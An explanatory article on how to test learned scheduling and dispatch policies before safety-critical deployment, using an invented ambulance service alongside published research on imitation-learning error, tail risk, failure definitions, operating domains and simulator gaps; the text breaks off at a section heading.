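# How to test learned schedulers and decision policies before safety-critical use

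## What learned schedulers decide and what reliability means

A learned scheduler is a program that repeatedly decides which task gets which resource and when, using a rule learned from data or in simulation. This rule, called a policy, maps what the program observes to its next action. Researchers have built learned schedulers to choose which power-station generators to start, to order jobs on factory machines and to send ambulances to emergency calls. Older schedulers follow a short rule written by a person, such as taking the job with the earliest due date, or search for a good plan with a mathematical solver. A trained policy can produce better schedules than the short rule and answer faster than the solver, but nobody wrote it, and it is hard to tell from its code what it will do in unusual conditions.

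Someone has to test a policy before relying on it where a bad decision can injure people or stop an essential service. The usual test of prediction software, the share of correct answers on held-out examples, is poorly suited to testing decision policies.

### An invented ambulance dispatcher

Suppose a county ambulance service runs ten ambulances from six stations and receives about 60 emergency calls in a 12-hour shift. The service and its numbers are invented. Its human dispatchers send the nearest free ambulance to each call, return it to its home station afterwards, and keep records of every shift. The service is considering a learned policy that would decide which free ambulance to send to each call and where that ambulance should wait after it finishes, which comes to roughly 120 decisions a shift. Each shift is one episode, meaning one complete run of the policy.

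Real counterparts exist. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained a dispatcher on San Francisco's 911 call data and compared it with the nearest-ambulance rule, which is common in practice. They describe the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for decisions in sequence, and its vocabulary fits the invented service too:

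- The state is the situation at the moment of decision: where each ambulance is, what it is doing, which call has just arrived.
- The action is the choice, such as "send ambulance 4".
- The transition is the change to the next state. It depends partly on the action and partly on chance, since nobody knows where the next call will come from.
- The reward is a number that scores each step. Here it is minus the minutes the patient waits.
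- The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training usually aims at the highest return on average.

A small example shows why the return matters more than any single reward. Two ambulances are free. A is 4 minutes from a new call and B is 6 minutes away, so the usual rule sends A. If a second call then comes from beside A's station, B needs 14 minutes to reach it, and the two patients wait a total of 18 minutes. If B had gone first, A could have reached the second patient in 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If the second call has probability p, the average total wait is 4 + 14p minutes when A goes first and 6 + 3p minutes when B does, so B is the better choice once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

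We can't judge whether B is the right choice without estimating what tends to happen next. Using a reward that only adds up minutes also involves an unstated ethical decision, that it is fair to impose a certain two-minute delay on the first patient for the sake of a second patient who may never call.

### Three ways to learn a policy

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The training program runs many simulated episodes, tries different actions and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. In *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a rule this way for job shops, workshops where each job must visit several machines in a set order. The method needs a simulator and a reward but no examples of good decisions. Mistakes in the simulator or the reward end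 up in the policy.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, which can be an optimization algorithm. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer computed the best possible ambulance dispatching for seven past days, with every call known in advance, and split the solutions into training examples, each pairing a state with the best action in it. As few as 250 states were enough for training. Over 14 later days, the learned policies cut the mean response time by up to 30% compared with the rules used in practice, though with 25 ambulances in busy hours the gain over the stronger of two rules was only about 2.5%.

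A third route, offline reinforcement learning, trains a policy using only a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. The policy may depart from the logged actions where the rewards suggest something better. In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) classify training as imitation if it treats the logged action as the right answer, and as offline reinforcement learning if the logged rewards guide it. The same log can be used for both, but its coverage is limited because it contains no outcomes for actions that no dispatcher took.

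### Why sequences are harder to test than single predictions

Each decision a dispatcher makes changes the starting point for every later one, whereas a program that reads X-rays can misread one image without changing the next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of the problem. Suppose a policy disagrees with its expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. When the policy runs on its own for T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, compared with Tε if its errors were independent. A mistake at step t can put the system in a state missing from the training data, and then all the remaining T − t decisions may also be wrong. Summed over every step at which the first mistake could happen, these errors grow with the square of T. *Toward the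 Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track.

For the invented dispatcher, T is 120. With an error rate of one in a thousand, measured on the expert's shifts, we would expect 0.12 mistakes per shift, but the worst-case bound is 14.4.

How close a real system comes to that bound depends on how easily it can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also showed that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is measured in the states that the policy itself reaches. When plenty of ambulances are free, u is small because another vehicle covers the gap. On a stretched shift, a single poor choice may leave half the county uncovered for an hour. The San Francisco results are consistent with this. Adding training states from deliberately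 poor dispatching helped when the fleet had 25 ambulances, but generally did not help when it had 50.

That addition is a variant of DAgger, proposed by Ross and colleagues, that takes less work. DAgger runs the partly trained policy, collects the states it reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each and retrains on all the data collected so far. It often works well, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. The two results are compatible because u can be as large as T.

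How fast errors compound also depends on the kind of action. Choosing an ambulance from a list is a discrete action, and the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Setting a drug dose or a generator's output is a continuous action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The result covers smooth policies without elaborate randomness that learn only from an expert's data, including by offline reinforcement learning. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this exponential growth.

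Even high agreement with past decisions is weak evidence, because it measures ε in the states those decisions led to rather than the states the policy would reach. At some point, testing has to include running the policy. The natural unit to count is the episode, since 120 decisions in one shift are not 120 independent trials.

### Solver-led, shared and model-led systems

A learned policy rarely acts alone. Other software may complete, check or replace its output, and a person may make the final decision. In a review that classifies 101 studies, Liu and colleagues sort scheduling systems by which component has binding control over the schedule. A learned output is binding if it fixes or removes a choice and no later component can undo that.

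In a solver-led system, the learned part only provides suggestions. In one of the reviewed studies, O'Malley and colleagues schedule power-station generators by giving a mathematical solver a learned starting plan. The solver can overwrite any part of the plan, so a poor one mostly just slows the solver down.

Control is shared when a learned component decides part of the schedule and a conventional one decides the rest. In *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (2025), a factory replans repeatedly as work proceeds. Each time, a learned classifier picks which operations stay on their previously assigned machines, and a solver then decides everything else. If the classifier freezes a bad assignment, the solver can do no better than the best plan that includes it.

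In a model-led system, the learned part makes the consequential choices, and the rest of the software only applies fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues' job-shop dispatcher is an example, because its policy chooses the next operation from those the workshop's rules allow.

Whether a system contains an optimiser doesn't determine whether it is model-led. The San Francisco dispatcher uses an optimiser to match ambulances to requests, but the optimiser only picks the assignment with the highest learned scores, so by this test the system is probably model-led. The invented dispatcher is also model-led, because its policy selects an ambulance and a fixed check rejects vehicles that are already busy.

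The response a patient receives depends on the whole release path, which includes every step from the incoming data to the decision as carried out. In the invented service, that path runs from the call-taker's entry of the address and the vehicles' position reports, through the policy and the busy check, to a human dispatcher who confirms or overrides, and then to the radio message. A test of the policy alone would miss a position report that is three minutes old. It would also give the wrong speed because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model's computing time excludes any search, repair and checking that follow it. Similarly, a solver's proof of optimality covers only the choices that the learned part left open. Backup procedures also need their own tests. In one system in the review, the designers had provided a simpler method for cases where the learned order of jobs was contradictory,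 but no test ever triggered it.

### Average performance and reliability

Suppose two policies for the invented service both average 8 minutes per call over ten shifts. One averages between 7.5 and 8.5 minutes on every shift. The other averages 7 minutes on nine shifts and 17 on the tenth, so it is less reliable even though its overall average is the same.

Researchers' measures of this difference come largely from Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still builds on them. Chan and colleagues separate variation over time within one training run, variation between training runs, and variation between episodes of one finished policy. For each, they measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, adjusted for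 trends where training is still under way. They measure risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst tenth. In the example above, the worst tenth of the second policy's outcomes average 17 minutes.

An algorithm that performs well on average is not necessarily reliable. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot-control tasks. The two with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, both ranked relatively poorly on spread and risk after training.

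Variation between training runs comes from the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports on four robot-arm policies trained with the same recipe on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in the seed. In ten episodes each, they failed to start moving 8, 7, 4 and 0 times. Averaging over seeds takes more training runs than many studies can carry out. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty around the average score was about 90% of that score with two training runs, 40% with three and still 22% with five.

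An ambulance service, though, uses a single policy, and the average over seeds describes the training procedure that produced it. Published results for an algorithm are therefore weak evidence about the service's particular policy, and retraining on next year's calls creates a new policy that needs new tests. If a team trains five policies with different seeds and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and the team can find out how much only by testing the policy on new episodes.

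Patients are exposed to the variation between episodes, which a mean can hide. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates this with a policy that has a safety cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes is 100. Tetteh and Fleming also tested policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. The worst-tenth averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the mean would have been enough to catch them. Only the policy from an algorithm called CPO fits the paper's title exactly, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139, and it accomplished very little of its task.

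Averages can also hide a badly served group within each episode. In simulations for *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024), a policy trained for fast response responded fastest overall when call volume was high. It was best for one category of incident but worse for the other, possibly because it favoured incidents that take less time to handle. An ambulance policy could similarly serve outlying villages badly, and this might not show in the county's mean response time or in its worst tenth of shifts.

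CVaR can also miss rare failures. The worst-tenth average of 100 shifts uses only ten of them. If a breakdown occurs in one shift in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 shifts includes one.

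## Stating what counts as failure and where the policy may operate

Failures can be counted only if two people reading the log of the same shift would agree on whether it contains one. "The dispatcher must be safe" is too vague for that. A testable requirement lists the harms to prevent, translates them into conditions that a program can check against an episode's log, limits how often episodes may break those conditions, and names the situations in which the limit applies. The team should write all of this before it sees any test results, because nearly every policy is safe under some definition, and the team could otherwise choose a definition to fit the results.

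### Listing hazards

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treat accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. This suits decision software, which can cause harm even when every component works as designed. The analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then map which component controls what, look for control actions that could produce a hazard, work out why those actions might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

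The mapping step is hard for a learned policy because one neural network may handle navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, with no separate parts to diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, present a version called RL-STPA that divides the task into phases. The policy still trains on the whole task, but the analysts test each phase separately under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They then look for unsafe actions in the recorded runs.

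Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, work through the method for a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The losses to prevent are injury to a person, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed delivery. One hazard is flying too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. STPA sorts unsafe actions into four forms, which also fit the invented dispatcher:

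| Form | Drone near an obstacle | Invented dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | Does not avoid the obstacle | Leaves a life-threatening call unassigned while an ambulance is free |
| Wrong context | Swerves when nothing is there | Sends a district's last ambulance to a minor injury |
| Wrong timing | Starts to turn too late | Assigns an ambulance only after the call has waited several minutes |
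| Wrong duration or strength | Turns too little to clear the obstacle | Keeps an ambulance at a quiet station after demand has moved |

The drone then flew past a single tree 20 times at each of several wind speeds. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, 95% of the time at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. A cluster of three trees cut its success rate to 90% without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles that do not vary in size. They had earlier reported that adding wind to the training raised the success rate at 9 metres per second from 55% to 95%.

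Twenty flights are weak evidence for a safety limit. A drone that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and at 4.5 metres per second this one had already failed once. The success rate also leaves out the separation constraint that the analysis itself produced, so it counts some flights that broke the constraint as successes. In still air the drone got past the tree on every flight, but the 2026 paper notes that it broke the 0.25-metre minimum, whereas the 2025 slides list the minimum as maintained.

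### Hard constraints and costs

Some hazards call for a hard constraint, which the policy must never break, and others for a cost, which adds up over the episode and must stay within a limit. Sending an ambulance that is out of service breaks a hard constraint. Minutes in which a district has no ambulance nearby are a cost, because every ambulance service has some. If the team treats an unanswered cardiac arrest as just another cost, a policy can leave one unanswered and still stay within its limit by doing well on everything else.

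Many safe-learning algorithms limit the average cost over all episodes during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives a stricter form, which requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1. No number of test episodes can confirm a probability of exactly 1, so a test has to allow some small probability δ of an episode exceeding the limit.

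*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode relates to a limit on the probability that an episode contains any. If the average is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ of episodes can contain an unsafe step, because each of those episodes adds at least 1 to the total. A limit on the probability does not guarantee the same limit on the average. If one episode in 10,000 contains 30 unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the probability meets a limit of 0.0001, but the average is 0.003, which is 30 times that limit.

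Checking a per-mission limit against an average can hide failures. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) required a simulated delivery vehicle to spend no more than 20 time steps of a mission in zones that could damage its load. They checked this against the average over 1,000 missions, which was 15.9, so many single missions could have gone over 20. In 250 missions that began close to an obstacle, the average rose to 23.5 and the share that reached the goal fell to 57.6%, below the required 60%.

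### Counting a missed goal as a failure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a definition of failure for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but cannot inspect it. If d is the safety budget, the largest total cost the buyer will accept in one episode, then

episode fails = (goal missed) or (total safety cost > d).

The "or" matters because a policy can avoid all safety costs by ending each episode immediately. GS and colleagues call this a "safe but useless policy".

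They applied the definition to simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit adds 1 to the safety cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, so a budget of 100 allows 100 steps of speeding. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCar, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The policies were trained with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that optimise only for reward, and with their "Lagrangian" versions, which also penalise safety cost and raise the penalty while the cost is above a limit. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes without added noise and with d = 100. Six of the twelve results are below.

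| Task | Policy | Goal missed | Over budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

A policy passed if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, meaning that its true failure rate was unlikely to be higher than that. TRPO did excellently on SafetyAnt when judged only by task completion, but it broke the speed budget in nearly every episode. PPO-Lagrangian passed on SafetyPointGoal when only safety violations counted as failures, but failed when missed goals counted too.

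TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar passed both tests separately but failed the combined one. Its missed goals and safety failures occurred almost entirely in different episodes, so the combined failure rate was nearly the sum of the two separate rates, and the bound on it was 5.1%. Only the TRPO-Lagrangian policies on the other two tasks passed the combined test. Each policy came from a single training run.

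### How the budget changes the verdict

GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a limit of 25 on average cost but tested with a budget of 100 for each episode. TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyAnt had an average cost of about 30, slightly above its training limit, yet none of its 10,000 episodes without noise went over 100. If the buyer had used 25 as the budget for each episode, that policy would have failed often.

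The paper reports a test of this only for TRPO-Lagrangian. The percentages below are upper confidence bounds on the combined failure rate, averaged over nine combinations of small worst-case disturbances to the policy's observations and actions.

| Task | d = 25 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 250 | d = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | 79.5% | 37.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| SafetyPointGoal | 47.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
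| SafetyCar | 46.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

With the pass mark at 5%, all three policies fail at a budget of 50, two pass at 100 and all three pass at 250. These results are averages, and at a budget of 100 SafetyAnt failed in two of the nine combinations. The results also depend on the pass mark. At a budget of 100, no policy passes with a mark of 2.5% and all three pass with a mark of 10%.

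A larger budget can reduce the number of safety failures but not the number of missed goals. In a version of the test with random Gaussian noise, the average bound for SafetyAnt stayed at about 68% for every budget from 100 to 1,500 because the remaining failures were missed goals.

The simulated ant's budget of 100 speeding steps is arbitrary. For a real system, someone has to justify the budget by the harm it permits before finding out which policies meet it.

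### A failure condition for the ambulance service

For the invented service, it would be too strict to fail a shift whenever a patient with a life-threatening emergency waits more than 15 minutes. In England in July 2026, 90% of responses in the most urgent category arrived within 14 minutes 23 seconds, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), so probably a little under a tenth took more than 15 minutes. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) put about 8% of calls in this category, which would be about five of the invented service's 60 calls per shift. If late arrivals are independent, nearly four shifts in ten would fail, many of them because no ambulance was close enough for any dispatcher to send in time. With a limit of one failed shift in 10,000, this rule would reject every policy and the human dispatchers as well.

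Suppose the team instead writes that a shift fails if any ambulance the policy sends takes more than 15 minutes to arrive. A policy that never sends an ambulance would pass every one of a million simulated shifts, and so would one that answers only the calls next door to a station.

Human organisations make the same mistake. Until the 2017 reform, England's main ambulance target was to reach 75% of urgent calls within 8 minutes, and the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock. For a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment, the first vehicle was one that could not carry them, often a motorbike. Control rooms sent several vehicles to the same patient to stop the clock, and one in four ambulances turned back before reaching the scene. Under the new rules, when a patient needs transport, only the vehicle that transports them stops the clock, except in the most urgent category.

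A better definition for the invented service counts a shift as failed if any of these happens:

- The policy leaves a call unassigned for more than two minutes while an ambulance able to carry the patient is free.
- For a life-threatening call, it sends an ambulance with an expected journey of more than 15 minutes when another suitable one could arrive sooner than that.
- Some district has no ambulance within 20 minutes' drive, although at least four are free, for a total of more than 30 minutes in the shift.

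The two-minute rule is the goal, and a policy that does nothing fails it. The 15-minute rule is a hard constraint, but it still allows the earlier choice of an ambulance 6 minutes away over one 4 minutes away. The last rule sets a cumulative limit of 30 minutes, which a policy can exceed by leaving part of the county without ambulances, even if each of its choices is defensible on its own. The service's clinicians would have to justify each number.

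All three rules count only failures the policy could have avoided, so a shift can pass them and still go badly. The service should therefore track response times separately. If a patient waits 25 minutes in a shift with no recorded failure, that is a reason to check the rules and the journey-time estimates behind them.

The team can test its definition of failure before it tests any learned policy. The definition should fail a dispatcher that sends nothing and one that always sends the farthest ambulance, and it should pass most shifts in the service's own records. This check also catches simple mistakes. In the formulas that Imrie and colleagues printed for their delivery vehicle, the labels for "hit the obstacle" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so the formulas literally require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the swap is probably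 a typing error, but a program would have applied the formulas as written.

The limit of one failed shift in 10,000 is 500 times stricter than the 5% in *CORE-RL*. With two shifts a day, the county could expect one failed shift in about 14 years. If 50 similar counties adopted the policy, they could expect one among them about every 100 days, so a failure rate that is tolerable for one service may not be tolerable across all of a vendor's customers.

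### Declaring the operating conditions

The limit also needs a statement of where it applies, which car makers call the operational design domain. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the traffic and road. Experts usually write the list of conditions by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from data. Data may reveal combinations that the experts forgot, though a log contains only conditions that have already occurred.

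*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) follows European regulatory guidance and keeps separate lists of operating parameters for the whole system and for its learned component. The component's list is more detailed and gives each parameter's range and how often each value occurs (its distribution). The paper also calls for scenarios outside the limits, to show what the system does there.

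The invented service might declare these conditions:

| Condition | The policy may run when |
|---|---|
| Ambulances on duty | There are 8 to 10 |
| Demand | No more than 10 calls arrived in the past hour |
| Hospital handovers | The average wait is under 45 minutes |
| Roads | Both river bridges are open and there is no ice warning |
| Vehicle positions | Every report is less than 60 seconds old |

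Handovers are on the list because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital cannot answer calls. The control room can check all five conditions during the shift. A limit of 90 calls per shift would not work, because nobody knows the total until the shift is over. When a condition no longer holds, the human dispatchers take over. The next half hour still counts towards the policy's record, because the policy may have left the ambulances in bad places.

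A team can make almost any policy pass by narrowing its operating conditions, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did when they limited the drone to light winds. This is legitimate if something measures the wind and keeps the drone on the ground when it is too strong. But narrower conditions also mean the policy is switched off more of the time. For an ambulance service, that could include the busiest hours, when better dispatching might help most.

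How often each condition occurs matters as much as the range of conditions. Suppose the policy fails in one of every 20,000 ordinary shifts but in one of every 500 stretched shifts, which have eight ambulances on duty and close to ten calls an hour. If 2% of shifts are stretched, the overall rate is about 0.9 failures per 10,000 shifts, which is within the limit. If a bad winter raises the share to 5%, the rate rises to about 1.5 per 10,000, which is over the limit even though every shift is within the declared conditions.

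## Choosing a testbed and finding what it leaves out

The hypothetical ambulance service can't test a policy on patients to see whether it fails. Most testing therefore happens on a testbed, which is a simulator, a benchmark or a small physical set-up that stands in for the real system. A simulator imitates the system in software. A benchmark fixes a task and a scoring method so that different teams can compare results.

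Every testbed leaves out some features of the real setting. If a failure depends on one of them, a policy can run for a million simulated episodes without failing that way.

### What each kind of testbed represents

| Testbed | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Job-shop benchmark sets | Jobs that visit machines in a set order, with every duration known in advance | Breakdowns, late changes and other chance events |
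| Safety Gymnasium | Simulated robots that move among hazards, with a separate count of safety costs | The sensors, wear and delays of any particular real robot |
| ICU-Sepsis | Drug and fluid treatment of patients with sepsis, estimated from hospital records | Whatever happens within a four-hour step, and the effects of doses that doctors rarely gave |
| Grid2Op | Operation of a power transmission grid in steps of a few minutes | Electrical disturbances that last seconds or less |
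| Flatland | Trains that share a track network and sometimes break down | The length of trains, signalling equipment and staff |
| Replay of recorded work | Real arrivals in their real order | The results of choices that nobody made |
| Small physical set-up | Real sensors, motors, networks and delays | The size and variety of the real site, and most rare events |

Job-shop sets are useful for comparing a learned rule with an exact solver when the only problem is ordering the jobs. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that the widely used set by Taillard involves no chance. Grid2Op and Flatland are closer to an operator's daily decisions. Grid2Op started at RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, and Flatland started at Swiss Federal Railways. Both have been used in public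 competitions.

Results from the same benchmark are not always comparable, because the policies tested may receive different information. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offered the robot tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* as a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five of these tasks but changed the description of the state in a way that made learning easier. Comparison is harder still where no common benchmark exists. Stöckermann and colleagues list 23 studies of learned dispatching in chip factories, 16 of which used a custom factory model for at least some of their tests.

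A replay uses recorded demand, so the ambulance service's test would include real clusters of calls that a simulator might smooth away. But when the policy sends a different ambulance from the one in the records, the replay has to estimate how long that ambulance would have taken, and everything later in the shift depends on that estimate.

### What simplicity buys

In a small enough testbed, a program can compute the best possible result. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into a decision problem with 716 states. Each of its 25 actions combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. In the simulation, 78% of patients survive when doses are picked at random,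 and 88% survive under the best possible policy. A learned policy that scores 83% has closed half the gap between the two. In a real hospital nobody knows the best achievable rate, so 83% would be much harder to interpret.

Simple testbeds also let testers change one thing at a time. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides robot-control tasks in which the tester can repeat the same disturbance to the commands, the measurements or the robot's inertia. If two policies face identical disturbances, any difference in their results comes from the policies. In an ambulance simulator, the tester can do the same by giving both policies the same calls.

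This simplicity can hide dangerous doses. In ICU-Sepsis, if a dose appears about 20 times or fewer in the records for a given state, the simulator gives it the average effect of the more common doses. A policy that orders a dangerous, very rare dose therefore gets the results of ordinary care. This probably also helps the random policy reach 78%.

The 88% is the best result possible in the model and may not be achievable with patients. Some of the model's probabilities are based on little more than 20 records, and a probability near 80% estimated from 20 records has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A program that searches for the best policy will therefore favour doses that look good partly by luck. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

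### Late or inconsistent information

Most simulators show the policy the true state immediately, but on a real site, news of a change takes time to arrive. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) measured the effect of this delay on a single simulated machine. Jobs arrive every 8 time units on average and take 5.5. The scheduler reads the state of the waiting jobs, picks one, and commits to it 0.85 time units later. During that delay, the plant's record-keeping software may block the job, a physical fault may make it impossible, or a worker may override the choice.

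Hoss and Klarmann compared two ways of carrying out the same decisions. Under direct execution, the scheduler commits to its choice regardless of any updates. The alternative adds a software layer that checks for updates until the scheduler commits. If an important update arrives, the layer cancels the choice and runs the scheduler again.

Their main measure was mean weighted tardiness,

T = (1/N) Σ wᵢ max(0, Cᵢ − dᵢ),

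where Cᵢ is the time at which job i finishes, dᵢ is its due date, wᵢ is its priority and N is the number of jobs. Jobs that finish early count as zero. The table gives the results for three ranges of information delay, with 50 replications per condition for each scheduling rule.

| Delay | Range (time units) | Delays shorter than 0.85 | Tardiness, direct | Tardiness, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
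| Low | 0 to 0.3 | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| Medium | 0.1 to 1.5 | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| High | 0.5 to 3.0 | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The third column, which follows from the ranges, explains most of the pattern. Checking for updates helps only if they arrive before the scheduler commits. At low delay nearly all of them do, and checking cuts tardiness by 91%. At high delay most arrive too late, and checking cuts tardiness by about 5%, less than the uncertainty Hoss and Klarmann report for the medium-delay figures. Under direct execution, faster information made no clear difference because the scheduler did not check for updates before committing.

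Hoss and Klarmann also found that the check did not reduce throughput, but their test could hardly have revealed a loss. The machine has only enough work to fill about 69% of its time, so it can catch up after a cancelled choice. On a machine that is always busy, repeated cancellations might reduce throughput.

The test used two simple rules, earliest due date first and shortest job first, and no learned policy. It shows how much the software around a scheduler can matter, but not how a learned policy would perform. Such a policy might learn to avoid jobs that are likely to fall through, or it might do worse than the simple rules because it trained on perfect information.

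For the invented dispatcher, the 0.85 time units correspond to the gap between reading the ambulances' positions and sending the radio message. If a human dispatcher takes 40 seconds to confirm, a last check can catch a vehicle that reports a flat tyre in that time, but not one whose report takes a minute to arrive. Testing in a simulator with instant reports wouldn't reveal either case.

### Refused actions and human overrides

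A simulator usually carries out whatever the policy chooses, but real systems refuse some actions. Some testbeds account for this. Grid2Op replaces an illegal action with no action, and ICU-Sepsis replaces the effect of a rare dose with an average effect. Neither substitute is likely to match a control room, where a refused assignment uses up time and someone has to choose again.

Hoss and Klarmann propose keeping four separate records for each decision: what the policy chose, how the plant's software responded, what physically happened, and whether a person intervened. In the ambulance service, the log might record that the policy chose ambulance 4, the dispatch software accepted it, the crew could not leave because of a faulty door, and the dispatcher sent ambulance 7. If the log contains only "ambulance 7 sent", nobody can tell whether the policy made a mistake.

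These records also help separate bad decisions from bad information. The policy is at fault if it chooses an ambulance that its own data list as out of service. But if the ambulance broke down a minute earlier and the report had not arrived, a better policy would have lacked that information too. In the one-machine test at medium delay, direct execution went ahead with about 16 jobs per run even though the conflicting information had already arrived. With the check, that number fell to zero, but about 49 invalid attempts per run remained.

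The testbed also needs to include human overrides, because each one changes the state from which the policy continues. Hoss and Klarmann set the probability of an override at 7%. At that rate, the invented dispatcher's shift of about 120 decisions would include about eight overrides. The real rate might be higher on stretched shifts, when dispatchers have the strongest reasons to distrust the policy and the least time to choose well themselves. If so, a simulator without overrides would be least accurate for the shifts when failures are most likely.

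### Computing delay

Many simulators pause simulated time while the policy computes its decision, so a slow policy looks as good as a fast one. A solver might take a few hours to schedule a whole chip factory, but Stöckermann and colleagues note that machine breakdowns and varying job times would make that schedule out of date within minutes.

A small physical set-up can reveal delays that a simulator's designers didn't think to include. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained a policy in simulation to send two robots back and forth between two machines and a drop-off area. They then ran it on two real robots in a space six metres square. A laptop simulated the machines, and the robots only drove, with their arms disabled.

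The policy was trained at 20 commands a second. In simulations of the harder of two layouts, more frequent commands led to more deliveries, and at rates above 20 the robots had no collisions. On the real robots, in the easier layout, performance improved when the rate doubled to 40 but fell at higher rates. At 120 it dropped sharply, and one box was knocked slightly.

One reason is that the robots' laser sensors gave only about 34 readings a second, so at higher command rates the policy often acted on an old reading. But the simulation included this limit and some sensor noise, and the higher rates still did better there. Abdalwhab and colleagues also point to delays in communication, position estimates and motor control. They ran each setting only once on the real robots, for one minute, so the best command rate remains uncertain.

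A simulator can at least keep its clock running. For the invented service, it should time the whole release path on the computers the control room will use, while calls keep arriving.

### Shared causes of failure

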